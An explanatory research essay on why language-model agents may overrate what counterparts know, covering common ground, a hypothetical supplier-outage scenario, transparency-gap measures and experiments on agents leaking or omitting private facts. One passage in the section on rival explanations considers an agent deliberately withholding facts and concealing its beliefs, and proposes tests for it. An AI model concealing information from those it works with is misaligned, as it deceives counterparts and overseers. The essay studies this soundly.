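# Unshared context and the illusion of transparency in language-model agents

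## What each agent can see, and the error this may cause

The illusion of transparency is a bias that psychologists have described in people, in which a person overestimates how well others can discern what that person knows, intends or feels. A language-model agent might make a similar mistake. Such an agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool (a search, a database query, a command on a computer), reading the result and choosing the next step. Developers put these agents to work in teams and have begun to let them deal with one another on behalf of different owners. Each agent then works from text that its counterpart, the agent or person who receives its messages or reacts to its actions, has mostly not seen. Agents may act as if the counterpart knew that text too. If they do, they could misread each other's behaviour and escalate a dispute that a sentence of explanation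 might have settled.

### What a context window holds

The context window is the text a language model can read when it produces its next output. The model's only other information is what it learned in training. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide for developers, lists the usual contents: system instructions, tools, external data and message history. Whoever deploys the agent supplies the system instructions, or system prompt, which typically set out its role, goals and limits. Tool outputs accumulate as the agent works, so after an hour the window may hold price tables, file listings and many error messages. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the other party usually receives only the answer.

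On long tasks, an agent's context can include material from earlier sessions. An agent can write notes to a file and load them later. Anthropic describes a Claude model playing Pokémon that kept tallies over thousands of game steps and, after its context was cleared, read its notes and carried on. Another technique is compaction. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the model summarises it, and a new window opens with the summary in place of the full record. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the new window also holds the five files the agent opened most recently. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose details that turn out to matter later. It seems easy for a summary to lose track of who has been told what. For example, it might include the fact that a server is down but omit that nobody outside the company knows.

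Two agents in one conversation therefore share the messages and often little else. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, built experiments on exactly this division, with pairs of agents booking hotel rooms, selling cars and negotiating supplies. Each agent had its own system prompt, including a description of what counted as a good outcome for it, under a heading that told it not to reveal this. Only natural-language messages passed between the two. Neither could read the other's tools, tool results, calculations of utility or reasoning. (The failure they were after is a different one, in which an agent drops its assigned role and starts to talk like its partner.)

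Commercial standards set much the same limits on what agents can see. Google's specification for Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents from different vendors, lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent receives a card describing the other agent, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through.

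An agent's private context is the part of its context that a given counterpart has not seen. Economists call it information asymmetry when parties hold different information, and an agent can create this asymmetry by delegating. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent, which is a helper agent that a main agent starts for a narrower job, normally begins with none of the main agent's conversation. The main agent can pass it only a written prompt, so the prompt must include any file path, error message or earlier decision that the subagent needs. The subagent may read dozens of files, but it returns only its final message, which the main agent may shorten before a user sees it. Two copies of the same model working for the same person can therefore have very different information.

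Some agents do share context. Claude Code also allows a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, and some multi-agent systems give all their members a shared state. Whether a fact is private therefore has to be checked for each counterpart in each system.

### Common ground

Common ground is what the parties know and know each other to know. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the more important second half of this definition with Ken and Maggy, who agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. For the plan to be common ground, each must expect the meeting, believe that the other expects it, believe that the other believes this of them, and so on without end. For two people, the first four levels alone come to thirty propositions, which is implausibly many to keep track of.

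The philosopher David Lewis avoided the regress by asking what the shared belief rests on. On this account a proposition is common ground if there is some basis for it, such as a spoken agreement, that meets these conditions:

1. Each party has information that the basis holds.
2. The basis indicates to each party that both have that information.
3. The basis indicates the proposition to each party.

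The test applies to agents with little change. A message that both agents can see in the conversation is a good candidate for a basis. An error message from one agent's tool fails condition 1 because the other agent does not know it exists. If the other agent learns of the same fault separately, both know about it, but it is still not common ground because neither has reason to think the other knows.

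Grounding means establishing common ground by asking, confirming and repairing misunderstandings. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In their example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. He had not succeeded in asking his question until she understood it. Clark and Brennan also argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding, such as an "uh huh", a fitting next turn or continued attention, and not just the absence of complaint. People aim to understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand.

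A good deal of this evidence disappears when the parties are programs exchanging text. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites a finding that people in conversation start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, and argues that AI intermediaries remove the occasions for it. In the paper's invented example, a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry but doesn't specify whether the action is to be prepared or carried out. The assistant picks the more serious reading, the ministry's own assistant interprets the letter as an order, and the minister interprets the lack of hedging in the summary as urgency. Abbaschian finds four ordinary mechanisms in the sequence, and "an overestimation of what is shared" is only one of them, which is a good reason not to attribute every misunderstanding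 between agents to a single cause. Because the example is invented, it shows how such a chain could go wrong but doesn't establish how often this happens.

### The two biases in people

Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998), in *The illusion of transparency*, gave the bias its standard definition, a tendency to overestimate how well others can discern one's internal states. In one set of their studies, people who lied overestimated how detectable their lies were. They propose that the cause is anchoring, in which people start from their own vivid experience and adjust too little for the fact that others lack it.

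The curse of knowledge is the failure to set aside what one knows when judging or acting for someone who knows less. The term comes from economics. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave 51 business students reports on eight companies and asked them to forecast each company's 1980 earnings. Other participants later received the same reports with the actual 1980 figure filled in, and had to guess the average forecast of the first group. They earned money for guessing well. The right approach was to ignore the extra figure, and on average they could not. Camerer and colleagues model the guess as a mixture:

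guess = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (uninformed forecast)

When w = 0, the informed person sets the extra knowledge aside completely, and when w = 1, the person guesses as though everyone had it. In a hypothetical case where the uninformed forecast is $3.00 and the true result is $4.00, a guess of $3.40 gives a w of 0.4. The measured bias generally fell between 0 and 1. Telling people the correct answer after each guess did not reduce it, but trading in a market with real payoffs cut it by about half.

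Diamond Shamrock, one of the eight companies, is an example that suggests how the curse may work. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980, and the report included the fact that an acquisition had temporarily taken about 30 cents off the 1979 figure. This detail stands out to a reader who knows the 1980 result only because it explains that result. Such a reader may think that any attentive person would have added the 30 cents back, even though the uninformed readers had not seen the 1980 figure.

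The curse of knowledge and the illusion of transparency are closely related, and the usual examples do not always distinguish them. Camerer and colleagues describe people at w = 1 as thinking that everyone else has their information, which is already a mistaken belief about what others know. In an experiment by Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, participants tapped out the rhythm of familiar songs on a table, and listeners tried to name them. According to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, listeners identified 3 songs out of 120, whereas the tappers had predicted a success rate of 50%. Temple Law treats this as an example of the curse of knowledge, but a tapper who expects the listener to recognise the tune is also overestimating how much the tapping conveys. The difference can still be tested. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) report a study of negotiators whose results the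 curse of knowledge alone could not explain.

### An outage that only one side can see

Suppose that a manufacturer's agent has sent an order to a supplier's agent every morning for months. One morning its ordering tool returns an error: the manufacturer's payment system is down and should be back in two days. The manufacturer's agent sends no order that day or the next. Only the manufacturer's agent has the error message in its context window. The supplier's agent sees months of daily orders followed by silence, which would look the same if the customer had gone to a competitor or was holding out for a lower price. This example is invented, but Shekkizhar and colleagues enforced the same division of information in their procurement setting.

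The buyer's agent could go wrong here in at least three ways, and from the supplier's side they may be impossible to tell apart.

The agent may leave out what the supplier needs without being mistaken about what the supplier knows. If asked whether the supplier knows about the outage, the agent would correctly answer that it does not. It may say nothing because no instruction tells it to report faults, or because it cannot send a message while the ordering tool is down. Its system prompt may even forbid it to discuss internal problems, in which case it is following instructions and arguably makes no error.

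The curse of knowledge would show up when the agent has to judge or speak for the supplier. If the manufacturer's planning staff ask what the supplier will do this week, the agent may predict that the supplier will keep the usual stock in reserve because the system will be running again by Thursday. That forecast would make sense if the supplier had read the error message, but the supplier has not seen it. Likewise, if the staff ask the agent to play the supplier in a rehearsal of the next negotiation, it may have the supplier bring up the outage unprompted. In such cases, the agent might still answer correctly if asked directly what the supplier has seen. Its second-order belief (its belief about what another party believes or knows) would then be correct, but the agent would have failed to use it.

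Only the third error is the illusion of transparency in the strict sense, because here the second-order belief itself is wrong. The buyer's agent assumes that the supplier already knows about the outage, or can tell from the pause that orders will resume, so it sends no explanation. If the supplier's agent then releases the reserved stock to another customer, the buyer's agent may read this as a hostile move by a party that knew why the orders had stopped.

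Here, "believes" refers to what an agent reports when asked or what its actions assume, and implies nothing about inner experience. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec trace the human illusion to people's experience of their own states, but a similar pattern in a language model's output would not show that the model has such experience. An agent's reports and actions can also conflict. It might say that the supplier is unaware of the outage and then write to the supplier, "as you know, our system is down". That sentence alone would be weak evidence of a mistaken belief, because "as you know" might just be a stock phrase the model learned from business letters in training.

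Varying the situation gives better evidence. An experimenter could tell the buyer's agent to inform the supplier of anything relevant that the supplier does not yet know. If the agent had merely omitted the outage, and it has a working channel, it should now report it. An agent under the illusion of transparency would still send nothing, because it believes the supplier already knows about the outage. The experimenter also has to check what was in the supplier's agent's context window. If that agent had received an automatic notice of the outage, the buyer's agent would be right to think it informed. A measure of the illusion therefore has to take the probability an agent assigns to its counterpart's knowing a fact and subtract the rate at which the counterpart does know it, as the transparency gap does.

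## How unshared context could lead an agent to overrate what others know

The transparency gap for a fact x can be written as

gap = p − r

where p is the probability agent i gives to its counterpart j's knowing x, and r is the rate at which j does. In a single run, the counterpart either knows the fact or does not, so to get a rate an experimenter has to repeat the situation and keep i's own information the same throughout.

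Suppose the manufacturer's agent learns of a payment outage from its ordering tool. An automatic notice reaches the supplier's agent in 20 out of 100 runs, but the manufacturer's agent cannot see whether it arrived. The right answer is then 0.2. An agent that answers 0.9 has a gap of 0.7, while one that answers 0.05 has a gap of −0.15 and would tend to explain things the supplier has already heard.

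Silence does not reveal the gap, because the choice to send a message also depends on what the message costs. Suppose that telling an uninformed supplier is worth 10 points to the manufacturer's agent, and telling an informed one is worth nothing. The agent should then write only if (1 − p) × 10 exceeds the cost of writing. Here are three agents, all with r = 0.2:

| Agent | p | Gap | Expected value of telling | Cost of telling | Writes? |
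|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, free to send a quick note | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | No |
| B, whose prompt discourages talk of internal faults | 0.2 | 0 | 8 | 9 | No |
| C, free to send a quick note | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

A and B behave identically, although only A is wrong about the supplier. C is also badly wrong but writes anyway, so a researcher who counted omissions would wrongly flag B and miss C. Averaging over facts can also mislead, because an agent that overrates the supplier's knowledge of the outage by 0.6 and underrates its knowledge of the restart date by 0.6 has an average gap of zero.

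### A wrong belief or an unused one

Abbaschian separates holding a mistaken model of the other party from failing to apply a correct one, and writes the sender's choice of words as a probability distribution:

X ~ p(x | M, K, c)

X is the message, M the meaning the sender wants to convey, K the sender's working model of what the listener knows, and c the rest of the context. If K overstates what the listener knows, a sender who follows it will explain too little. The sender can also produce the same message by failing to use an accurate K. The transparency gap is positive in the first case and about zero in the second.

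Abbaschian illustrates the mistaken model with a stylised hospital handover. One clinician tells another that a patient has "some abdominal discomfort", while thinking of moderate pain and a low red blood cell count that suggests internal bleeding. The clinician assumes the colleague understands this, but the colleague takes it as an ordinary complaint after surgery. A laboratory task illustrates the unused model, where a participant has an accurate model of what a director can see but doesn't apply it. The director asks the participant to move "the tape". Both can see a cassette tape, but the participant reaches for a roll of adhesive tape in a slot whose back visibly blocks the director's view.

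Terms do little to distinguish a mistaken belief about what is shared from an error made despite a correct belief. Abbaschian classes both the curse of knowledge and the illusion of transparency as mistaken beliefs. *ZenGen* (2026), which lists social skills for language models, likewise uses "curse of knowledge" for the failure in which "model-known information is implicitly assumed shared". But the curse can also occur when the belief is correct, so a study that reports it may have found either error. Abbaschian's evidence comes from people, and the paper predicts that independent coders will disagree most about distinctions like this one.

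### Why an agent might make the mistake

Four mechanisms could plausibly give an agent a false belief about what its counterpart knows. Experiments have tested part of each mechanism, but it is still conjecture that any of them produces such a belief.

The most basic reason an agent could overrate what others know is that text in its context window has no reliable label showing who else has seen it. Chat formats typically mark whether a passage came from the system prompt, a user or a tool, but not who else has read it. If an outage error and a supplier's last email are in the same window, the agent has to work out for itself that the supplier has seen only the email.

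Models can infer what a character believes when the text states who sees what. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a test in which a character can see only one of two painters, and the model has to name the colour the character would believe the painted object to be. Three models with 3 billion parameters failed or were unreliable. One of them reached 87% accuracy, but its score differed by 28 points depending on whether the visible painter acted first or last, so it was partly repeating the most recent colour. Three models with 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that a sentence stating that one character can see another creates a "visibility ID" inside the model, which the model uses when it processes later words.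 If this hypothesis is right, the model would have no visibility ID to use for an ordinary tool output with no such sentence nearby.

However, *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) found that flagging a fact as inaccessible to a character made the character use it less often but did not eliminate the leak. Most of the models correctly stated what the character could perceive, so the leak seems to come more from failing to use a correct belief than from holding a false one.

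A model may also have learned to write from an all-knowing position. Novels and histories often tell readers what every party knew, so a model that continues such text has practice in using all of the facts at once. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) found that models did better in social simulations when one model wrote every speaker than when speakers really had different information. That fits the idea, though a writer who holds all the facts also has an easier job. In Zhang's more direct test, models leaked hidden facts nearly as much when they wrote a line as the scene's author as when they spoke as the character. The claim that training text is the cause remains a conjecture, because a proper test would have to vary that text.

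Another possible source is the agent's working vocabulary. An agent that runs twenty analyses needs names for them, and it may keep using those names in a report to someone who has never heard them. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traced 53% of the unexplained labels that agents had coined to the agents' own files, memory or tool-call arguments. Agents do carry labels over from their work, but an agent could produce the same report by reusing the nearest available name, without forming any view of what the reader knows.

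Finally, copies of one model may expect each other to reason alike. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model the same scene of eight coloured balls and had them choose simultaneously, without exchanging messages. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and in the other only if both did. Agents that predicted each other's choices before acting were right more than 90% of the time when they had to match, but only about 30% of the time when they had to differ. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent predicting its own copy only reproduces its own reasoning.

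Both copies could see the same balls, and the predictions concerned actions. Private context could make the same habit go wrong in another way. The manufacturer's agent might ask what it would conclude in the supplier's place, answer with the error message still in its context window, and attribute to the supplier a conclusion the supplier has no way to reach. The study did not test this. Knowing that the partner is a copy also does not seem to be enough for agents to coordinate. Yuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Hayler and colleagues in which the researchers told agents this and the agents still failed to settle on a convention.

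### Sufficiency, selection and utilization

An agent can know exactly what another agent lacks and still fail to inform it. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) built tasks whose best answer can be calculated, so they could locate where information was lost. They distinguish sufficiency (whether the message format can carry what the decision needs), selection (whether the sender picks out and sends the relevant evidence) and utilization (whether the recipient uses what arrives). They mainly tested two open-weight models, the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, and checked some results on a small Gemma 4 model.

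A delivery of connectors gives a simple example of the sufficiency problem. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type was delivered. Each type is equally likely in both the order and the delivery. When asked for the probability that the two match, each agent correctly answers 50%, whichever type it has seen. Combining these answers still gives 50%, but if the agents had told each other the connector types, they would have known whether the two matched.

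Chu and Shen call the cost of sending such reports in place of the evidence the reporting loss:

Δ = R\*(P\*) − R\*(U) = I(Y; U | S, P\*)

Y is the yes-or-no outcome, S is the information all agents share, U is their private evidence, and P\* is the set of correct probabilities they would report. R\* is the lowest average log loss achievable with the given information, where log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. The term on the right, conditional mutual information, measures how much the private evidence could still reveal about the outcome to someone who already has the shared information and the reports. The two sides are equal because the agents calculate their reports from S and U, so the reports add nothing once both are known.

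In the connector example, the best forecast from the reports is 50%, which has a log loss of −log(1/2), or log 2. A forecast based on both connector types has zero loss. The reporting loss is therefore log 2 nats, about 0.693 (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). The reports remove none of the uncertainty, although neither agent made an error or assumed anything false about the other.

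Probability reports can work well elsewhere. If the agents' private observations are independent of each other once the outcome and the shared information are fixed, Bayes' rule recovers the full answer:

logit(joint probability) = sum of logit(each report) − (n − 1) × logit(probability from shared information alone)

Here n is the number of agents and logit is the logarithm of the odds. The subtraction ensures that the shared information counts only once. Suppose three sensors are each 70% reliable, all three indicate a fault, and the shared information leaves the odds even. The combined probability of a fault is then about 93%. In Chu and Shen's version of this task, both Qwen models recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

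The formula also predicted fairly accurately how much performance would suffer. On 60 orders that involved connector type, capacity and temperature, combining the probability reports gave 44 correct answers for every model tested, while passing on the specifications gave 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right local probabilities, so their shortfall came from the format. In a further task with nine levels of reporting loss, the extra loss that Chu and Shen measured for the larger Qwen model was within 0.020 nats of the prediction every time. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) also studies agents that send each other beliefs instead of observations, and identifies a form of calibration as the condition for using such messages reliably. The connector case is a reason for caution, because both reports are accurate but don't determine the answer.

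Chu and Shen tested selection with a lookup task. One agent holds a manual with a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and another knows which code has come up. If only the manual holder may speak, it has to cover every possible code. If the other agent sends the code first, the exchange needs only six bits for the code and one for the answer, even with 64 entries. With a limit of 64 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a fixed rule of sending as many entries as would fit gave 74 correct answers out of 100. Sending the code first gave 100 out of 100 for both Qwen models. When both agents could see the code from the start, both methods scored 100. For the larger model, the benefit of sending the code first was 0.484 nats greater when the code was private than when it was public (95% confidence interval 0.421 to 0.548).

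The manual holder in this task omits the crucial entry because it cannot tell which entry is crucial, even though it may have an accurate idea of what its counterpart knows. The manual's length was also part of the problem. When Chu and Shen compressed the manual into hexadecimal digits, all of it fit within the limit and the advantage of asking first disappeared. Scores fell when the models chose the entries themselves. The fixed rule sent seven entries, while the larger Qwen model sent 4.9 on average and scored 69, and the smaller one sent 2.8 and scored 66.

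In the order-checking task, some omissions came from the instructions. When the agents took turns contributing facts, the two Qwen models got 10 and 7 of the 60 cases wrong, and each time a needed fact was missing. The same model answered each case correctly when it received all the facts. The instructions had advised the first speaker to send at most two facts, although its three relevant ones would have fitted. An observer might have concluded that the speaker left out the third because it thought its partner already knew it.

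Gemma's results are more suggestive of an illusion of transparency. In 32 of 50 lookup exchanges, the agent that held the error code failed to send it, usually because it passed on an empty message. The method that should have helped then produced 35 correct answers, compared with 37 for the fixed rule. Gemma answered correctly in all 16 cases where the final reader received both the code and the requested entry. An agent might omit the code because it thought everyone could already see its question, or because it misunderstood the procedure. Chu and Shen did not ask the model what it believed the manual holder knew. The smaller Qwen model also sometimes left out the code, which accounts for all 18 of its errors in the lookup exchanges where agents took turns. In 17 of those 18, the final reader gave the wrong answer with complete certainty despite the missing code.

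A receiver can fail to use information even when nothing is missing. Chu and Shen gave the larger Qwen model a complete manual of 1,024 entries, in hexadecimal form, together with the code. The model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, and all 25 when it had the same prompts and eight times the reasoning allowance. Someone who looked only at the three wrong answers might have blamed the sender for an omission, even though it had sent everything.

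These tasks are small and synthetic, with rigid message formats, and they don't measure what agents believe about each other's beliefs. They do show that when a counterpart learns less than it should, this is only weak evidence of a transparency gap.

### Telling the explanations apart

Two more explanations lie outside Chu and Shen's framework. One is that the sender never understood the matter or never looked at it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. The other is that the sender knows the fact and knows that the counterpart doesn't, but deliberately withholds it, as a buyer's agent might to protect its bargaining position.

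Each rival explanation needs a different control. The table lists what an experimenter could change in the outage example, or a similar task, and the expected result of each change.

| Rival explanation | Control | If the rival is right | If the sender wrongly thinks the counterpart knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor selection | Name the facts that matter and ask the sender to pass on any the counterpart lacks | The sender now includes the fact | The sender still leaves it out |
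| A format that loses information | Allow free text with ample space | The fact gets through | The sender leaves it out despite the space |
| A recipient that ignores the message | Check the delivered text, and run a full-information control | The fact was in the message, and the recipient failed to use it | The fact was absent, and the recipient succeeds once it has everything |
| A sender that never understood | Quiz the sender on the fact before it writes | The sender fails the quiz | The sender passes and still omits the fact |
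| Deliberate withholding | Lift any secrecy instruction and reward the sender for the counterpart's success | The sender discloses the fact | The sender sees no need to disclose it |

Withholding is the hardest of these explanations to rule out by asking the agent, because an agent that conceals a fact may also conceal what it believes about its counterpart. Changing the agent's incentives is a way to test for withholding without relying on what the agent says. The full-information control can show that the recipient would have used a fact, but not why the sender left it out.

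An agent that passes all of these checks might still have a correct belief and fail to use it. An experimenter could test for this by telling some senders that nobody outside the company has seen the outage message, and telling others nothing. If the notice lowers p and the sender now explains the outage, a false belief probably caused the earlier silence. If p was already low and the message stays the same, the sender has the other problem Abbaschian describes, a correct model that it does not apply.

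All of this requires a reliable value of p. Asking for it before the agent acts could prompt the agent to think about its counterpart when it otherwise wouldn't. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) describes a design for card games and similar settings that avoids this problem. The model first chooses its action. The researchers then ask for its belief about the game's hidden state in a separate call that doesn't include the action, and check whether the action was the best response to that belief. In the baseline condition, the stated beliefs were poor, covering only 16% to 29% of the distance from a uniform guess to the correct probabilities. Those beliefs were about a game, not another agent's knowledge, but a stated p for the supplier could be just as unreliable, so an experimenter should check it against what the agent does.

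## Experiments on setting aside one's own knowledge

Researchers first used short stories to test whether models act on what they say other people know. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations that characters leave and rejoin. GPT-4 correctly answered all the questions about who knew a given fact in only 26.6% of cases, compared with 87.5% for people. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separately tests whether models can state what another person knows and whether they can use that knowledge. In one story, Mary carries a can of mouldy crisps to the cashier. In an updated version of the test, GPT-5 was right 98.5% of the time about whether characters knew facts such as the mould, but only 64.4% of the time about what they would do next and 40.0% (worse than a coin toss) about whether their behaviour was reasonable.

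Both tests use questions with known correct answers about a conversation or story, whereas an agent has to decide for itself what to write to its counterpart.

### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

Zhang had models speak freely as a character while their context window held a fact the character could not know. Games and simulations often create this situation, because the software records who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, and passes all of it to the model that writes one character's lines.

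In one scene, a volunteer called Mira Sen is out of earshot when a colleague, Alex, says that the glove is in the church, and the record marks the remark as inaudible to Mira. When asked what Mira had learned about the glove, the model Qwen3.5-9B replied as Mira, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church". In a separate call, the model correctly answered that Mira had not heard the remark.

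Every scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene the broom is in the stairwell, and the model's reply changed to match. Zhang scores each pair by net use:

net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

The subtraction removes lucky guesses. Suppose a model ignores Alex and suggests the church in one reply out of ten, whatever the scene. Those replies count as using the hidden fact in the glove scene and as naming the twin's fact in the broom scene, so they add nothing to net use across the pair. Net use reaches 100 percentage points only when every reply names its own scene's fact and none names the twin's. It resembles the weight w that Camerer and colleagues measured in people, because both are zero when the extra knowledge makes no difference. However, net use describes a set of replies and can't show whether any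 single reply was a leak or a guess.

Of the 480 scenes, 288 tested language and hearing, using characters from a role-playing game. The 11 open-weight models, none larger than 40 billion parameters, often used facts from speech their characters could not understand or hear. Net use was 67 points when two people spoke Chinese, Japanese or Spanish and the record listed only the languages the character knew, and 72 points when the speech was in English but marked as inaudible. No model scored below 45 on either. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise, the models named the hidden fact in 0.3% of replies, so they were getting it from the speech.

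Leaks occurred even when the companion did not ask for the leaked information. Net use was highest, at 82 points, when the companion asked what had been said, but it was still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 points when the companion asked what to do next.

The models could mostly state the limits of a character's knowledge, even though their replies went beyond them. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 were at least 87% accurate in judging whether the character had understood. Net use was 68 points in the scenes where a model answered correctly, almost the same as overall. The results for hearing were less clear. Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano answered correctly in only 34% and 54% of scenes, so some of their leaks came from misreading the record. Occasionally a single reply both stated the limit and contained a leak, as when a character claimed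 not to understand a word and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though."

The other 192 scenes hid facts in four ways. Half of these scenes used newly invented characters, about whom no model could have prior knowledge. In that half, net use was 75 points for unheard speech, 36 for speech in an unknown language, 61 for actions out of sight and 72 for private messages addressed to someone else. The private messages are the closest of the four to an agent's private context, and the models used them almost as much as unheard speech.

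Leaked facts also changed what characters did. Four of the models had to choose between two places to search, and switching the hidden fact from one place to the other moved their choices towards the new place by 49 to 63 points. This matters because a leak found only in speech could be a habit of dialogue writing that doesn't affect decisions.

### Stronger models and fragile compliance

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked facts that the character was not allowed to know. They used permitted facts in about 99% of replies, so they were not avoiding leaks just by refusing to say anything. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a leakage score of 26 points for speech in a language missing from the character's list. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high reduced this to 3 points, while its use of permitted facts stayed at 100%.

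The table gives net use in percentage points. The last two columns concern unheard speech under a shorter prompt, before and after Zhang changed four features of it.

| Model | Unknown language | Inaudible speech | Shorter prompt | Shorter prompt, four features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
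| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open weights) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

The four features were the system prompt, the character description, the layout of the scene record and the wording of the question. None of them changes what the character can hear. Yet Gemma-4-31B, which did not leak under the shorter prompt, went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the record changed, and from 0 to 96 on a new set of scenes. The character description had the largest effect on Qwen3.8-27B, taking it from 9 to 68 points. For two other models, the wording of the question made the biggest difference. A good score in one format is therefore weak evidence of a good score in another, so it is wise to measure a transparency gap in several formats.

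Among the smaller models, greater size did not improve performance. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 at 9 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the one large open-weight model in the study, did about as badly as the small ones.

The good results for proprietary models also concern facts placed in the context window, and knowledge from training may be harder to set aside. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models to play survey respondents who had never heard of a product or organisation. They paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a food supplement. Across 96 questions to each of two models, no respondent claimed to know the real item. Yet the five models rated real items with a favourable record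 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale.

For items with an unfavourable record, the average difference was close to zero, but this hid two opposite effects. The models rated such household chemicals 0.57 points below their twins on a question about the hazard, and such brands 0.63 points above theirs on a question about buying. A real name may look more familiar or plausible than an invented one, and Lee and colleagues had no human respondents to show how much of the difference would also appear among people without the knowledge. At the least, asking a simulated respondent what it knows is not enough to establish that the knowledge has no effect. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a 2026 study, told nine models to forecast past events using only what was known before a set date, and evidently concluded that this approach fails.

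### Writing as the author, and thinking first

To test whether models write from an all-knowing position, Zhang had the same 11 models write in three roles. They leaked 82 points for foreign speech and 87 for inaudible speech as the character, and 76 and 81 as the scene's author. They reached 95 and 97 as a narrator describing the scene, but a narrator is allowed to know everything, so those figures only confirm that the models could find the fact.

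The similarity between character and author is consistent with the idea but doesn't prove it. An author writing a line for an ignorant character also has to withhold the fact, so a model that is bad at withholding facts would leak them in both roles, whatever it had learned from novels.

Reasoning before the reply did little for most open-weight models. Across seven of them, the leak of foreign speech did not change measurably, and the leak of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash's leak of foreign speech rose from 63 to 89 points. In one case it noted in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language the character did not understand, but still gave away where the wallet was in its reply. Extra reasoning can help, as it did for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

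Reminders help more in story tests. When Gu and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet its own earlier answer about what a character knew, its accuracy in predicting what the character would do rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, whose accuracy rose from 28.9% to 63.2% with a reminder. They conclude that models have part of the missing skill but fail to use it unprompted. However, worked examples raised the same model's accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

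### Taking the fact away

Zhang tried several ways to stop the leak. The weakest was a rule in the prompt that the character knows only what they could perceive and understand. It lowered net use by about 20 points, from above 80.

The list-first prompt has the model list what the character can perceive and understand, then answer from that list. This cut net use of the hidden fact by 65% on average and barely affected the use of permitted facts. The prompt's success depended on whether the model kept the hidden fact off the list. Gemma-4-31B and three other models did so and then leaked almost nothing in their answers, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists for foreign speech.

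In a related method, self-filtering, the model rewrites the scene from the character's point of view. It tended to remove too much. Qwen3.8-27B reduced one remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who speaks Japanese, and its use of permitted Japanese speech fell from 86% to zero.

In the character view, software rather than the model goes through the record and replaces each event the character could not fully perceive with whatever they could still observe. If Alex hides a glove out of sight, the model reads only that Alex appears to put something away. Over the four channels, mean net use in the 11 models fell from 61 points to zero, use of permitted facts did not decline, and hidden facts no longer affected where characters searched. Deleting the event altogether also stopped the leak, but in the four models Zhang compared, characters then mentioned the part they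 should have noticed in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% with the character view.

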